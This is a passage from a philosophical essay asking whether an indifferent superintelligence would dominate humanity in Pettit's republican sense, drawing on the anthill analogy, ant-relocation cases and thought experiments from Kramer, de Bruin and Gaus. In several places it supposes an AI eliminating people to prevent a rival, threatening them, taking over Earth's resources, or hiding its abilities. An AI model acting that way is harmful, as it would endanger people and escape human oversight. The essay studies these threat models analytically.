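People can also fight back, or build a second AI to compete with the first. Ants can bite, but they can't build a rival to the road crew. These abilities give an AI a reason to negotiate, but also the reason to remove people that Soares describes. In the inequality above, the ability to fight raises c, what the AI would lose by taking people's resources, while the ability to build a rival adds to what it would gain by getting rid of them. An AI that people could easily hurt might prefer to make a deal. Once it could win quickly, people's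 ability to fight would protect them much less, and they might still be able to build a rival if it left them alone.

Finally, people can object and explain what they need. This would not move an indifferent superintelligence, but it could persuade others who had power over it, such as its developers, a court or another AI. Ants can't object, though some have benefited from people objecting on their behalf.

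### What happens to ants

Ants as a group are doing very well, even though the anthill analogy uses them to illustrate the fate of the weak. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or about 2.5 million for every person, and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. The researchers counted ants in pitfall traps and samples of leaf litter. Their estimate is between two and 20 times higher than earlier ones, which assumed that ants were about 1% of the world's insects, as they explain in The Conversation's *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants*.

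Builders destroy the nests on their site, and the ants a few fields away survive. If the likeness held in this respect, an indifferent AI would destroy some towns in its way and leave most of humanity alone, which would be a catastrophe but far short of human extinction.

However, ants may owe their numbers to the limits of what people can do. Roads and reservoirs leave plenty of ground around them, and no human project has needed the whole surface of the Earth or all of its sunlight. An AI that covered the planet with factories would leave humans much less room than people have left ants. Schultheiss and colleagues also warn in the same article that insect numbers are falling worldwide because of habitat destruction, chemicals, invasive species and climate change. Many ants help people by controlling other insects, but the usefulness of insects has not stopped the decline.

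The total number of ants also doesn't show what happens to individual species. *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen* (Berger, 2024), a set of slides for a German railway conference, gives the number of known ant species as about 13,500. Many of these could go extinct without visibly changing the total of 20 quadrillion ants. Humans are a single species, so the fate of one ant species may be a better comparison.

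Some ant species have done badly. One species of wood ant has died out on mainland Britain and survives only in the Channel Islands, according to Rewilding Britain's *Wood ant*, which attributes the decline of British wood ants mainly to habitat loss. England's rarest ant, the narrow-headed ant, lives only on a small nature reserve in Devon and the nearby verge of the A38, a trunk road. *Working to save England's rarest ant from extinction*, a government press release, describes how the agency that runs the road is helping to protect the nests.

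### Moving the anthill

The road crew in Musk's analogy builds without thinking about the ants, but in Germany this could break the law. The Federal Nature Conservation Act forbids catching, injuring or killing specially protected animals, which include all of the country's native mound-building wood ants. A builder who finds a nest in the way usually needs an exemption from the conservation authority, and experts have to move the nest.

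People often move ant colonies that are in the way of construction. *Umsiedelung von Waldameisenvölkern*, a guide from the German ant protection association Deutsche Ameisenschutzwarte, records the reasons for moving 4,800 wood-ant colonies between 1985 and 2010. The reasons include road building, as in Musk's example, and reservoirs, as in Hawking's.

Under the guide, planners should search the whole site and mark every nest before work begins. In spring, when the colony gathers near the top of its mound, the movers dig it out by hand. They take it at least 300 metres away, put sugar or bee food into the new nest, and return every five to seven days for the ants they missed. Even so, two in ten colonies leave the new site.

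Musk's own company, Tesla, planned to relocate ants from a building site. In February 2020, less than two years after he promoted the film containing the road example, it began clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for a car factory. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) cites German newspaper reports that Tesla would have to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats, and that workers would dig out numerous ant colonies with "shovels and little diggers". Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla searches for bats and resettles ants in preparation for German gigafactory* adds that Tesla had published a list of environmental measures. These reports describe plans, so they don't show that the ants were moved or that they survived.

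Tesla's motives are hard to separate from its obligations. Brandenburg's environment minister praised it for approaching conservationists "early and proactively", and Musk had proposed planting three times as many trees as the company cut down. But Tesla announced its plans for the wildlife after environmentalists had raised concerns, and German law protects wood ants.

A dispute in southern Berlin gives clearer evidence because the builder and the authority wanted different things. In July 2025, a nest of protected wood ants was found at Lichterfelde-Süd, where the Groth Group was planning a district of 2,500 flats. The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* reports that the developer applied to move the nest, but the authority refused because it was too late in the year for the colony to prepare a new home for winter. In BERLINboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert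 Neubausiedlung* (2025), Thomas Groth complains that the refusal could delay construction of rental flats. His project had already waited while 993 sand lizards were caught and moved.

By March 2026 a Berlin publisher was blaming the nest for much more. Schmeichel (2026), in *Wenn Ameisen das Bautempo bestimmen*, wrote that the authorities had abruptly stopped the project because of the ants, that Groth had therefore sold it, and that the ant now counted for more than the human being. In April the city government gave a different account in *Nach Teilrückzug des Investors*, its reply to a parliamentary question by Brychcy and Zillich (2026). It said that the parties had solved the problem of the extra nest together, that one anthill was no obstacle to the whole project, and that the work was on schedule. Groth had kept the land for 420 terraced houses, and the government did not know why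 he had withdrawn from the rest.

Groth was willing to move the ants, but the authority made him wait until they were likely to survive the move. A law that the builder found inconvenient therefore protected the ants, but its protection is limited. Berlin's official page *Artenschutz* (2026) explains how to apply for permission to move or destroy the nests of protected insects. According to Berger's slides, wood ants fall only under the general rules on environmental damage on railway projects with an approved landscape plan.

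Britain doesn't give wood ants this legal protection, but the Cairngorms National Park Authority's *Wood Ant Translocation* (2022) still treats moving a nest as a last resort, only for when a developer can't avoid the nest or protect it where it is. It also warns that moving a nest inevitably leaves some ants behind.

To prepare for widening the A9 between Inverness and Perth, workers dug up several large ant nests near Kincraig and carried them a short distance away in hessian sacks. The Press and Journal's *Ants nests moved to make way for dualled A9* reports that they supplied food to encourage the ants to stay. A local conservationist welcomed the move but feared that the workers had missed unmarked nests, and said earlier attempts in the area had a poor record. A spokesman for Transport Scotland, the government agency responsible for the road, called it part of the agency's commitment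 to biodiversity. The commitment may have been sincere, but British public bodies also have a legal duty to conserve wildlife, so even this builder was not acting purely out of kindness.

These cases show that very powerful creatures can make an effort to protect very weak ones, even though the ants could not bargain for it. But most of the protection came from people who used the law to restrain the builders. Some of those people like ants, and some value wood ants because they eat forest pests. Ants benefit because humans disagree with one another and have governments strong enough to control a construction company.

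A superintelligence more powerful than everyone else combined would have no such government above it. People could get similar protection only if they constrained the AI before it became too strong, or if there were several AIs and the ones that cared about people could restrain the others.

The reason for the care matters for domination as well as for safety. Unless an enforceable law protects a nest, a builder who spares it out of kindness can still destroy it tomorrow, just as a kind slave-owner can change his mind. If an AI moved people out of the way as carefully as the best German experts move ants, even though nothing required it to, people would be safer but would have no more control over what it did to them.

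### What is left of the comparison

None of these differences weakens the point that harm doesn't require malice. But one example can't show how likely such harm is, and a different animal would suggest a different answer. People hunted the passenger pigeon to extinction, but they feed dogs and take them to the vet. A writer who chooses ants has already assumed that the AI will have no use or affection for us.

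The anthill analogy also does not show that an indifferent superintelligence would drive humans extinct, since ants have survived all the roads and dams people have built. An argument for human extinction needs the further premise that the AI's projects would reach everywhere and leave nothing people could live on. The reasons for believing this come from arguments about limitless goals and the use of the sun's energy, which do not depend on the analogy.

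## Whether domination requires intention and awareness

An indifferent superintelligence might be called a hazard rather than a master because it would not be trying to do anything to people. But a master's state of mind usually matters little. A kind slave-owner wishes his slave well and is still her master. Still, it would be odd to call a man the master of someone he has never heard of, so some states of mind do seem to matter. Domination might require an intention to interfere, or an awareness that one could.

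### Why Pettit requires intention

Pettit's standard definition of domination comes from his 1997 book *Republicanism*. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes it. It has three parts:

- The dominating agent has the capacity to interfere.
- It can do so "on an arbitrary basis", which means that nothing outside its own will checks it.
- It can interfere in "certain choices" that the other person is able to make. An employer may dominate an employee at work, for example, without having any power over her at home.

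Intention is missing from the list because it is already part of what Pettit means by interference. In *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese translation of a 1996 article, Pettit (2010) describes interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen the choices someone faces. It can include force, threats or manipulation. Even a refusal to act can count, as when a pharmacist withholds an urgently needed drug for no good reason. But accidentally getting in someone's way, or happening to compete with them for scarce goods, does not count as interference.

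Pettit argues in *Republicanism* that without this requirement we could no longer tell domination from bad luck. If accidents counted, a neighbour whose tree blew down across your drive would be interfering with you just as much as one who chained the gate shut. Protecting people from domination would then include protecting them from storms, shortages and clumsiness. These can do more damage than a chained gate, but people deal with them by building levees and buying insurance, whereas they need enforceable rights against someone who can lock them in.

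In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit explains that his 2012 book, *On the People's Terms*, distinguished two kinds of obstacle to choice. Some obstacles "vitiate" a choice by removing or reducing a person's capacity to make it, as when a landslide buries the only road to town. Others "invade" it by putting it under another agent's control, as when a soldier on that road turns back anyone he dislikes.

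Pettit thinks landslides still matter to freedom, because a person who can't reach the town at all is not even a candidate for being free to go there. He also notes that losing a capacity can help someone else to dominate you. Villagers cut off by a landslide, for example, might come to depend on the one man who owns a boat.

If an AI covered the world's farmland with solar panels, it would certainly vitiate people's choice to farm, meaning that it would take away the resources they need to do so. It is disputed whether the AI would also invade that choice, meaning that it would impose its will on them.

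### The hazard argument

The argument that it would not runs as follows:

1. An agent dominates people only if it has the power to interfere with them intentionally.
2. An indifferent superintelligence would harm people only as a side effect of pursuing its goals.
3. Harming people as a side effect is not intentional interference.
4. Therefore, an indifferent superintelligence would endanger people without dominating them.

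Some philosophers would reject the first premise. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists Philippe Van Parijs among those who deny that an agent has to interfere knowingly. On this view, a builder who blocked your road without knowing that you existed would still have interfered with you. But that would not mean she dominated you, because domination is the power to interfere at will, and she can't do at will what she doesn't know she is doing. So even if Van Parijs is right about interference, domination still seems to require some knowledge on the stronger side.

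Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, takes a position between these two. Writing about freedom in general, he argues that an obstacle reduces it if some agent is morally responsible for the obstacle, whether or not the agent intended it. An intentional restriction is disrespectful because it shows ill will, and Hindriks thinks that a restriction due to indifference is disrespectful too. His view answers Pettit's worry about bad luck by excluding storms, for which nobody is responsible, without excluding everything unintended. The view is harder to apply to an AI, because an AI could pursue goals brilliantly without being something that anyone could sensibly blame.

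The third premise treats side effects as accidents, but an agent can foresee a side effect. Hawking's engineer knows where the anthill is, and it floods because she decided to fill the reservoir. The flooding is therefore not an accident, even though she is not trying to harm the ants.

Pettit's writings support both answers in such cases. In the 1996 article he says that people who interfere intend to worsen the other person's situation, and the engineer has no such intention. But he also says that someone who deliberately occupies the only available phone box, and so keeps you from making a call, interferes with you even if they have every right to be there. He doesn't say that they must be there to stop you. And Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, define a free choice as one in which nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere "voluntarily". The engineer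 floods the valley voluntarily, whatever her aim.

One reason not to count foreseen side effects as interference is that they are so common. A baker who opens a shop knows that the baker across the street will lose customers, and if this counts as interference, most people interfere with somebody every day. But Pettit can accept this result, because he doesn't think interference is always wrong. He says that even someone who stops an attacker interferes with the attacker. He objects to an unchecked power to interfere, and the law places many checks on a baker's power.

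The second premise is true for road crews but doubtful for an AI. An AI that killed people to stop them from building a rival, or threatened them to make them leave a valley, would be intentionally interfering with them, even if it gave them no weight.

Yudkowsky's AI, which wants human bodies for their atoms, is harder to classify. It takes people's bodies apart on purpose, and doing so removes every option they had. It therefore seems too generous to say that the AI intends only to use the bodies and merely foresees the deaths.

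Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The first premise is about what an agent has the power to do, while the other two are about the harm the AI would actually cause. A slave-owner might run a forge behind his slave's hut and otherwise leave her alone. He knows the smoke kills her vegetables, but he isn't trying to harm them. Every harm he does her is a side effect, so by the reasoning of the hazard argument he is only a hazard to her. But he is still her master, because he could sell her or lock her up whenever he liked.

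To reach its conclusion, the argument would need to show that an indifferent superintelligence lacked the power to interfere intentionally, and indifference doesn't show this. An AI that could build a shell around the sun could also close a road, even if it had no reason to. Pettit compares this kind of power to that of a doorkeeper. If a doorkeeper can shut any door at his own discretion, you go through an open one only because he lets you. He would keep this control even if he stopped caring who went through. Gädeke, explaining Pettit's idea, writes that someone exposed to another's power depends on that person "remaining benevolent or indifferent". A master's indifference can make life under him bearable, but he still has the power to interfere.

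A defender of the hazard view might reply that the AI's goals are fixed. If so, the claim that it could interfere if it wanted to is about a different AI with different goals. That AI doesn't exist, so it has no power over anyone.

Pettit has an answer to this, which he developed in reply to another critic. He distinguishes between cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you and cases where it is possible *that* some agent will come to have this power. Suppose your employer can fire you for talking about politics but lets you say what you like. It is possible for the employer to interfere, so the employer dominates you now. It is possible that a stranger will buy the company and gain the same power, but the stranger doesn't dominate you yet. You have reason to worry about the stranger only to the extent that the purchase is likely, whereas with the employer you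 also have a complaint about the power itself.

A superintelligence that already had the means to interfere with people would be in the employer's position, because only its own goals would stop it from interfering. However firmly those goals were fixed, it would still dominate people, just as a slave-owner whose kindness was equally fixed would still dominate his slaves. Whether people should care about a power that its holder will almost certainly never use is a further question. Before anyone builds such a machine, people are in the second position, and it doesn't dominate them, though they may have excellent reasons to worry about it.

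The hazard argument probably owes much of its appeal to the ants. It sounds silly to call a road builder the master of an anthill. Pettit would agree that she isn't, but his 1996 article gives a reason unrelated to her intentions, which is that only persons, or groups of persons, can be dominated. Ants therefore can't be dominated, however much power someone has over them. Humans would still be persons if something much cleverer came along, so they could be dominated in circumstances where ants could not.

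### Power that an agent doesn't know about

In Gädeke's example, a mugger in a park points a gun at you and demands your valuables. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates you. But on Pettit's account, domination doesn't depend on what a powerful agent does, so it isn't clear why the mugger has to point the gun at anyone. If carrying the gun is enough, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him.

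Gädeke reports two conditions that Pettit places on domination. The first is that the capacity to interfere must be more or less ready for use. A villain who left his gun at home doesn't dominate you today, though he might on another day. The second, the awareness condition, comes from a 2008 article and says that an agent must know it has power over someone in order to dominate them. Gädeke gives two examples of agents who fail this condition and so don't dominate you. One is a visitor to the park who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. The other knows about his gun but hasn't seen you yet, because you are at the far end of the park.

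In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that people who didn't know they had the resources to interfere would have a "material power" but would strictly be unable to interfere. This makes sense if having a power means being able to use it when you decide to. Suppose your neighbour has inherited a drawer full of old keys and doesn't know that one of them fits your front door. If he decided to walk into your house, he couldn't, because he wouldn't know that he had a way in. In the 1996 article, Pettit calls this kind of position virtual domination. He also applies the term to an agent who would be able to interfere if it recognised that a potential victim was there.

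The condition applies only to the stronger side. You can be under someone's power without knowing it. Pettit gives the example of a person who finds out afterwards that someone else could have interfered with them, and so was less free at the time than they thought. Usually everyone involved knows who has power over whom, because people care a lot about it and the sources of power, such as wealth or physical strength, tend to be easy to see. But Pettit doesn't make this common knowledge part of the definition. A superintelligence that kept its abilities secret could therefore dominate people who took it for an ordinary computer program.

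Pettit also uses the awareness condition to answer critics, including Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny, who have argued that his theory makes domination inescapable. Enough people acting together could always overpower you, whatever the law says, so if the ability to interfere is all that matters, every possible gang of strangers already dominates you. Pettit answers that strangers who might form a gang are not yet an agent that can do anything to you, even if they would all gladly join in, as long as they don't know that they could. He imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would support him in hurling insults or ordering the newcomer out. If each believed that he was the only racist in the room, then on Pettit's account they would not have the power to do this, even though there were enough of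 them.

Pettit reports two replies from Kolodny. The first is that ignorance is hardly an external constraint on the powerful, so it should not satisfy republicans. The second is that people are likely to discover the power they have. Pettit considers the first reply irrelevant. He accepts the second but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it already has.

Pettit's answer to the first is consistent, because a constraint limits the use of a power, whereas ignorance means there is no power to use. Still, Kolodny's point is awkward for republicans. They refuse to treat a master's kindness as protection because it is a fact about his mind that could change tomorrow, but the same is true of his ignorance.

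### Two builders and two AIs

Nobody can dominate ants in Pettit's sense, so the condition is easier to apply to builders if we imagine that the nest houses tiny people with plans of their own.

The first case is a builder who never saw the nest. She knows what her digger can do, but she doesn't know that anyone lives in its path. Like the gunman who hasn't spotted you, she doesn't dominate the inhabitants, even while her digger is destroying their nest. She is a hazard to them, and this would be true even if she were cruel and would have enjoyed destroying it on purpose.

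Now suppose that the builder saw the nest and drove on. Once she saw it, she could choose to go through it, go around it, or demand something from the inhabitants in return for leaving them alone. If nobody could stop her, she dominated them from that moment, and would have done so even if she had gone around. Whether driving through the nest was also interference depends on whether foreseen side effects count as interference, but she dominated the inhabitants either way.

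An aware agent dominates people only if it also has the means to interfere with them and nothing outside it checks that power. Thomas Groth knew exactly where the wood ants on his Berlin site were, but he couldn't do as he liked with them because he needed the conservation authority's permission.

The third case is an AI that doesn't represent humans at all, such as a system that manages the planet's energy using a model of the world that contains only temperatures, masses and flows of power. A city appears in the model as a warm patch. As Jaarte points out, Pettit holds that a dominating party must be an agent and can't be just a system or network. In the 2026 paper, Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably bring about its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. The energy manager does this, so it could qualify. But it is unaware of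 the people in the city, so even if it takes their sunlight and they all freeze, it vitiates all their choices without invading any, and doesn't dominate them.

In one intermediate case, an AI might represent people as moving obstacles but not as making choices. It could push them out of its way whenever it wanted, but it would not know that it could stop them from doing what they had decided to do. Pettit doesn't discuss such an agent. One reasonable test is whether the AI could control what people did, if it came to want this, without learning anything new. A man who put a gun in his bag years ago and never thinks about it would pass, because he would remember the gun when he wanted it. The visitor who doesn't know about the gun would fail. An AI that had detailed knowledge of people but never used it in planning would also pass, so it would count as aware of them.

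The last case is an AI that models humans fully and gives them no weight. It knows where people live, what they are trying to do, and how to stop them. If it also has overwhelming power and nothing outside it can keep it in check, it meets every part of Pettit's definition. It therefore dominates people despite its indifference to them, even if it leaves them alone for a thousand years.

An indifferent superintelligence would almost certainly know about people, so it would be like this last AI. The awareness condition is therefore a poor defence for the kind of machine Musk was using the road crew to describe, though it is a good one for a crew that flattens a nest without noticing it.

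### Whether noticing someone is enough

On Pettit's account, the gunman at the far end of the park begins to dominate you when he sees you, even if he takes no interest in you. It seems strange that seeing you could give him power over you, since he has the same gun and is standing in the same place as before.

The best defence of this result is that the glance changes what your safety depends on. Until he saw you, it depended on things like the distance between you, the fading light, and where he happened to be looking. Now it depends on what he decides to do. A theory that objects to people living at the mercy of someone else's decisions should care about this change, even if the chance that he will shoot stays the same or goes down. (It might well go down, if he is a careful man who had been about to practise his aim on the bushes behind you.)

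The result is harder to accept when people have to hide. Gädeke reports that Pettit applies the awareness condition even when your own precautions are the only reason the villain hasn't noticed you. Suppose Wells's artilleryman hides in the London drains so well that the Martians never learn he exists. Pettit would have to say that the Martians don't dominate him, although he has arranged his whole life around them.

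This looks even worse given Pettit's own test for freedom. He says people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the others' power to interfere. A man who can't come up to street level in case the Martians see him has good reason for fear. Pettit could reply that the man fears what would happen if the Martians found him. On this account, the man faces likely domination, which is bad enough to justify living in a drain, and he has also lost the ordinary use of the streets. So Pettit can explain what is wrong with the man's life without saying that the Martians already dominate him.

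I find this reply adequate for the Martians but less so for an escaped slave hiding in a swamp. Her owner can't interfere with her at will while he doesn't know where she is, yet most people would hesitate to say he had stopped being her master.

She is still legally his property, and anyone who catches her can send her back. This suggests that domination may sometimes depend more on standing arrangements than on what a particular agent knows or can do at a given moment, which is roughly Gädeke's view.

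Gädeke also doubts that the awareness condition solves the problem of the sunbather. The condition limits the mugger's domination to people he has noticed, but he may have noticed a dozen and ignored eleven of them. It still seems too broad to her to say that he dominates all twelve. Counting only the one at gunpoint would be too narrow, because domination would then require him to use his power and would no longer differ from interference. This is a real difficulty for muggers, who come and go, but it is less serious for a superintelligence with lasting power over everybody, since saying that it dominates everyone it knows about would not overstate the reach of its power.

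A last objection is that the condition seems to let someone avoid dominating others by not looking for them. If nests housed tiny people, a builder who searched her site for nests before starting work, as the German guide to moving wood ants advises, could come to dominate the inhabitants, while a builder who didn't search would not. Similarly, engineers who wanted an AI to avoid harming people would have to make it notice them, and if nothing could check its power, it would then dominate people whom it had previously only endangered.

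But this is a reason to put the careful builder under the control of a law or an authority, as Germany does, not to prefer the careless one. The ants would be right to want the builder to look for them, because she can then at least go around the nest, and to want someone who could stop her if she decided not to.

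## Powerful beings with no interest in the weak

On Pettit's account, an AI that knew about people and could do as it liked with them would dominate them even if it left them alone for a thousand years. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because if the AI never does anything to people, it isn't obvious what they have lost. Republicans and their critics have mostly debated this by imagining powerful people who don't use their power. Their examples include a slave-owner who is never there, a giant who hides in the hills, a woman who stands in front of a lift, and a former Soviet general who keeps nuclear missiles as a hobby.

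### The absent master

Suppose a Roman landowner inherits a farm in Sicily, along with a slave who works there. He has never visited, doesn't plan to, and barely remembers that she exists. She gets up when she likes and plants what she likes. He is more like the road builder than the kind master is, because he has no feelings about the slave.

Bryan (2021) notes in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* that Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner both count the slaves of absent owners as unfree. For republicans, the case shows that freedom can't be just the absence of interference, since a slave whose owner is absent is still a slave even though nobody interferes with her.

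The best-known critics of this view, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that power reduces freedom only if its holder uses it or might well use it. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, says that you are free to do something if you are able to do it. You are unfree to do it if you can't, but could if not for what other people do or are disposed to do. A purely natural limit, such as not being able to run a mile in under three minutes, is a "mere inability" and doesn't make you unfree.

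Carter and Kramer measure someone's overall freedom by looking at which options she can combine. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, gives the example of a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You can still keep either one, but not both.

The same reasoning applies to a slave. Suppose she can speak her mind or keep quiet today, and go to market or stay at home tomorrow, which makes four combinations. If her master locks up slaves who speak their minds, she can no longer speak today and go to market tomorrow, so she has three combinations left, even though each option is still open to her by itself. If there is only a 50% chance that he will lock her up, the threatened combination counts for half, and her total is 3.5. (The measures that Carter and Kramer actually propose are much more complicated.)

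Pettit objects that if only the probability of interference matters, a slave could free herself by flattering her master until he no longer wished to interfere. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, reports Kramer's reply, in which a bully named Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest grovels. Grovelling gives Ernest no new freedom, because he could always have got the apple that way. Barry still denies him every combination of options in which he eats the apple without grovelling.

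This account explains life under an attentive master well, but it explains much less about the farm in Sicily. An owner who takes no interest in his slave doesn't punish rudeness or reward flattery, so she loses no combinations by speaking her mind. Carter and Kramer can still count against her freedom the chance that he will turn up one day or sell her to a mine owner. But if that chance is small, they have to say he takes away very little of her freedom. Boccacci points out that such a slave might even have less freedom, in their sense, if someone released her and she became destitute.

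People living beside an indifferent superintelligence would be in a similar position. They would not need to please it, so on this view how much freedom they lost would depend almost entirely on how likely its projects were to affect them.

The absent master is an imperfect example of power without interest, however, because other people would help him enforce his claim if he made it, and the slave has no legal standing in the meantime. Readers who feel sure that she is unfree may be responding to her legal status rather than to what one distant man can do. A superintelligence would not need anyone's help to enforce its will, and might have no legal claim over people at all.

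### The Gentle Giant

Kramer's most famous example, from his 2003 book *The Quality of Freedom*, leaves out the law. As Boccacci retells it, a giant is born in a village and grows so strong and clever that she could subjugate everyone there. But she loathes the idea of interfering with the villagers, so she goes to live in far-off hills where she will never meet them. The chance that she will restrict anyone's freedom is effectively zero. Kramer thinks it implausible that she makes the villagers unfree, and he concludes that it must be the probable use of power that reduces freedom.

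Pettit would answer with his distinction between what an existing agent can do and the mere possibility that such an agent will arise. The giant dominates the villagers now because only her own will stops her from interfering. When she was a baby, it was only possible that she would come to have this power. Pettit treats an agent that exists but lacks the necessary resources like one that doesn't exist yet. An AI that its developers could still switch off would be like the baby.

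Suppose one village has a giant with a one-in-a-billion chance of interfering in any given year. Another has no giant, but there is a 1% chance each year that one will come over the mountains and enslave everybody. Carter and Kramer would say the village without a giant loses far more freedom. Pettit can agree that the people there have much more to fear. But he thinks the people with the giant have a complaint the others lack, because someone already has power over them, however unlikely she is to use it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether any objection remains when the probability of interference falls to zero.

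Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about what happens in imaginary worlds. Pettit replies that a power to interfere is a fact about the actual world, even though describing it means saying what would happen if its holder chose to use it. This seems right, and the same is true of many ordinary properties, just as a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it.

But the giant's power could be real without making the villagers less free. If she died in her sleep, Pettit would have to say that they had become freer overnight, although none of them would have a new option or a reason to act differently. Kramer's example is strong because her death would change the villagers' lives so little.

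### Tania at the lift

In 2009 the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin described a case, which Boccacci quotes in full, that isolates the disagreement even more clearly. Sue can reach her flat only by taking a lift. In one world, Tania stands in front of the button but moves aside whenever Sue approaches. Tania is strong enough to stop Sue, and no law prevents her from doing so because the country is in anarchy. The other world is the same except that Tania isn't there.

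Sue gets home just as easily in both worlds. De Bruin says she has equal liberal freedom in each, but more republican freedom in the world without Tania. A critic of republicanism will ask why Sue should care which world she is in. A republican will answer that in one of them she needs Tania's permission to go home, even though Tania always gives it.

Sue's liberal freedom is equal in the two worlds only if there was never any real chance that Tania would stay put. Carter and Kramer count how likely interference is, as well as whether it happens. If Tania had a 10% chance of refusing to move on any given day and by luck never refused, then on their view Sue was less free with her there.

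The anarchy in the story also affects whether Tania dominates Sue. Moen writes that Pettit and Skinner answer the charge that domination is inescapable by saying they want to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity, not to make interference impossible. Under a working legal system, Tania would be just as strong, but she would risk arrest by blocking the lift. Sue could then have enough protection to count as free.

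This helps republicans avoid treating every strong person as a master, but it would not help them excuse a superintelligence, because nobody could punish it. The superintelligence would be in Tania's position under anarchy, and no police force could change that.

### The general with a hobby

The example of the general comes from a passage in Gaus (2002), *Backwards into the Future*, which Bryan quotes. The general is a former Soviet officer in Ukraine who kept control of a battery of nuclear missiles during the 1990s "for old times' sake" and enjoyed keeping them in working order. Gaus, who had never heard of the general, accepts that he was a little less secure than he had thought. But he finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

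The general is closer to an indifferent AI than the giant is. He knows what his missiles can do, so the awareness condition doesn't obviously excuse him. His project doesn't involve firing them, and he seems neither to want to hurt anyone nor to be horrified by the thought.

Some republicans, including Frank Lovett, reply that the general can't dominate people with whom he has no relationship. Bryan rejects that reply and accepts the conclusion that Gaus finds absurd. He argues that the general does reduce other people's freedom, because nothing but his own inclinations stops him from launching a missile.

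Bryan thinks we should treat such a case as a symptom and look for its cause. The general has this power because governments didn't regulate weapons properly or enforce the laws they had. People in a country with good missile defences might be safe from him while their neighbours were not. The remedy is to track old weapons, enforce the law across borders and improve missile defences.

Bryan is willing to apply this reasoning widely. The political theorist Paul Sagar argues that if the general makes people unfree, then so does OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, because it could sharply raise oil prices. Sagar thinks this shows the republican view is implausible. Bryan replies that OPEC's power is a real threat to freedom and that the world economy needs reform.

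Accepting so many threats to freedom creates a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls "cheap domination". If a theory implies that domination is everywhere, calling something domination no longer tells us that it is a serious injustice. Bryan tries to limit this problem by counting only intentional interference that affects people's standing as citizens and could happen in circumstances fairly like our own, but these restrictions don't exclude the general.

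Bryan is right that it matters what would stop the general from launching his missiles. But Gaus could support all the same reforms for the sake of security. In real life, the general might sell his missiles, lose them to thieves, or die and leave them to an angrier man. The claim about freedom gives people an extra reason to disarm him only if he and his missiles are perfectly safe, and few people would then spend much money on disarming him.

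Bryan's remedies also depend on institutions stronger than the general. Such institutions might help people prevent a superintelligence from gaining unchecked power, but it would probably be too late to set them up once it had that power.

### The builder doesn't mind

Kramer's giant is harmless because she loathes interfering, and Tania is harmless because she always moves aside for Sue. The anthill builder has neither disposition. She doesn't care whether she destroys the nest, and her work regularly takes her across land where others live.

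Suppose that an indifferent builder has so many projects that there is a 5% chance each year that one of them will cross your land. If the chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the probability that you will lose your land within 20 years is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

You are more likely than not to lose it within 14 years, and the probability of losing it within 50 years is about 92%. By contrast, a giant with a one-in-a-billion chance of interfering each year has about a one-in-50-million chance of interfering over 20 years.

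The 5% figure is only an illustration. A builder who needed one small quarry might never come near you, while an AI that wanted as much land as possible would become more likely to reach you as it expanded. The risk would probably also vary by location. If the builder preferred flat ground, people in the valleys might be almost certain to lose their homes while people in the mountains kept theirs.

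How likely an indifferent agent is to harm you therefore depends on what it is trying to do. An agent that loathes interfering with people, by contrast, will try to avoid it whatever its other projects are. Kramer's argument that the giant leaves the villagers free relies on the giant's loathing, so it can't show that an indifferent superintelligence would leave people free.

Carter and Kramer would in fact have good reason to say that the builder reduces your freedom. On their approach, the option of farming your land for all of the next 20 years would have to be weighted by the 36% chance that you will be able to. Kramer's definition of unfreedom also doesn't require the builder to intend to stop you. If she paves your field, you are unable to farm it because of what she did, whereas a landslide would leave you with a mere inability. So even a philosopher who rejects Pettit's theory can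 distinguish an indifferent builder from a natural disaster. (Kramer's definition mentions only what other "persons" do, so applying it to an AI means treating the AI as a person for this purpose.)

This leaves two ways to protect people from a superintelligence: changing what it wants, so that it is as unwilling to interfere as the giant, and limiting what it can do. Among humans, these aims usually require similar measures. Moen argues that the legal rights that protect people from domination also make interference less likely, and so increase their freedom in Carter and Kramer's sense. But if nobody could limit a superintelligence's power, changing its goals would be the only option. Carter and Kramer could regard that as a complete solution to the problem of freedom, but Pettit could not.

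### Less freedom or less valuable freedom

As a compromise, Boccacci suggests that an unused power can make people's freedom less valuable even if it doesn't reduce how much freedom they have.

One reason to value freedom of speech and religion is that they help make someone a free citizen. A slave whose master lets her speak and worship as she likes has these freedoms too, but they can't make her a free citizen, because she has them only as long as he allows it. They may also do less for her autonomy, since she may adopt her master's religion out of admiration or fear even though he would let her keep her own.

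Power can also make it harder to plan. In Boccacci's example, a slave has to decide whether to have lunch now and coffee later, or the other way round. Lunch is worth 5 to her now and 10 later, while coffee is worth 7 now and 15 later. If she were sure to be free later, she should have lunch first, for a total of 20 instead of 17. But her master might call her away. If p is the probability that she will be free later, then

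- having lunch first is worth 5 + 15p on average;
- having coffee first is worth 7 + 10p on average.

Coffee first is the better choice only if p is below 0.4, so a slave who can't predict her master may choose badly. If p is really 0.9 but she thinks it is 0.3, she will have coffee first and get 16 on average instead of 18.5. She loses something even on days when her master leaves her alone.

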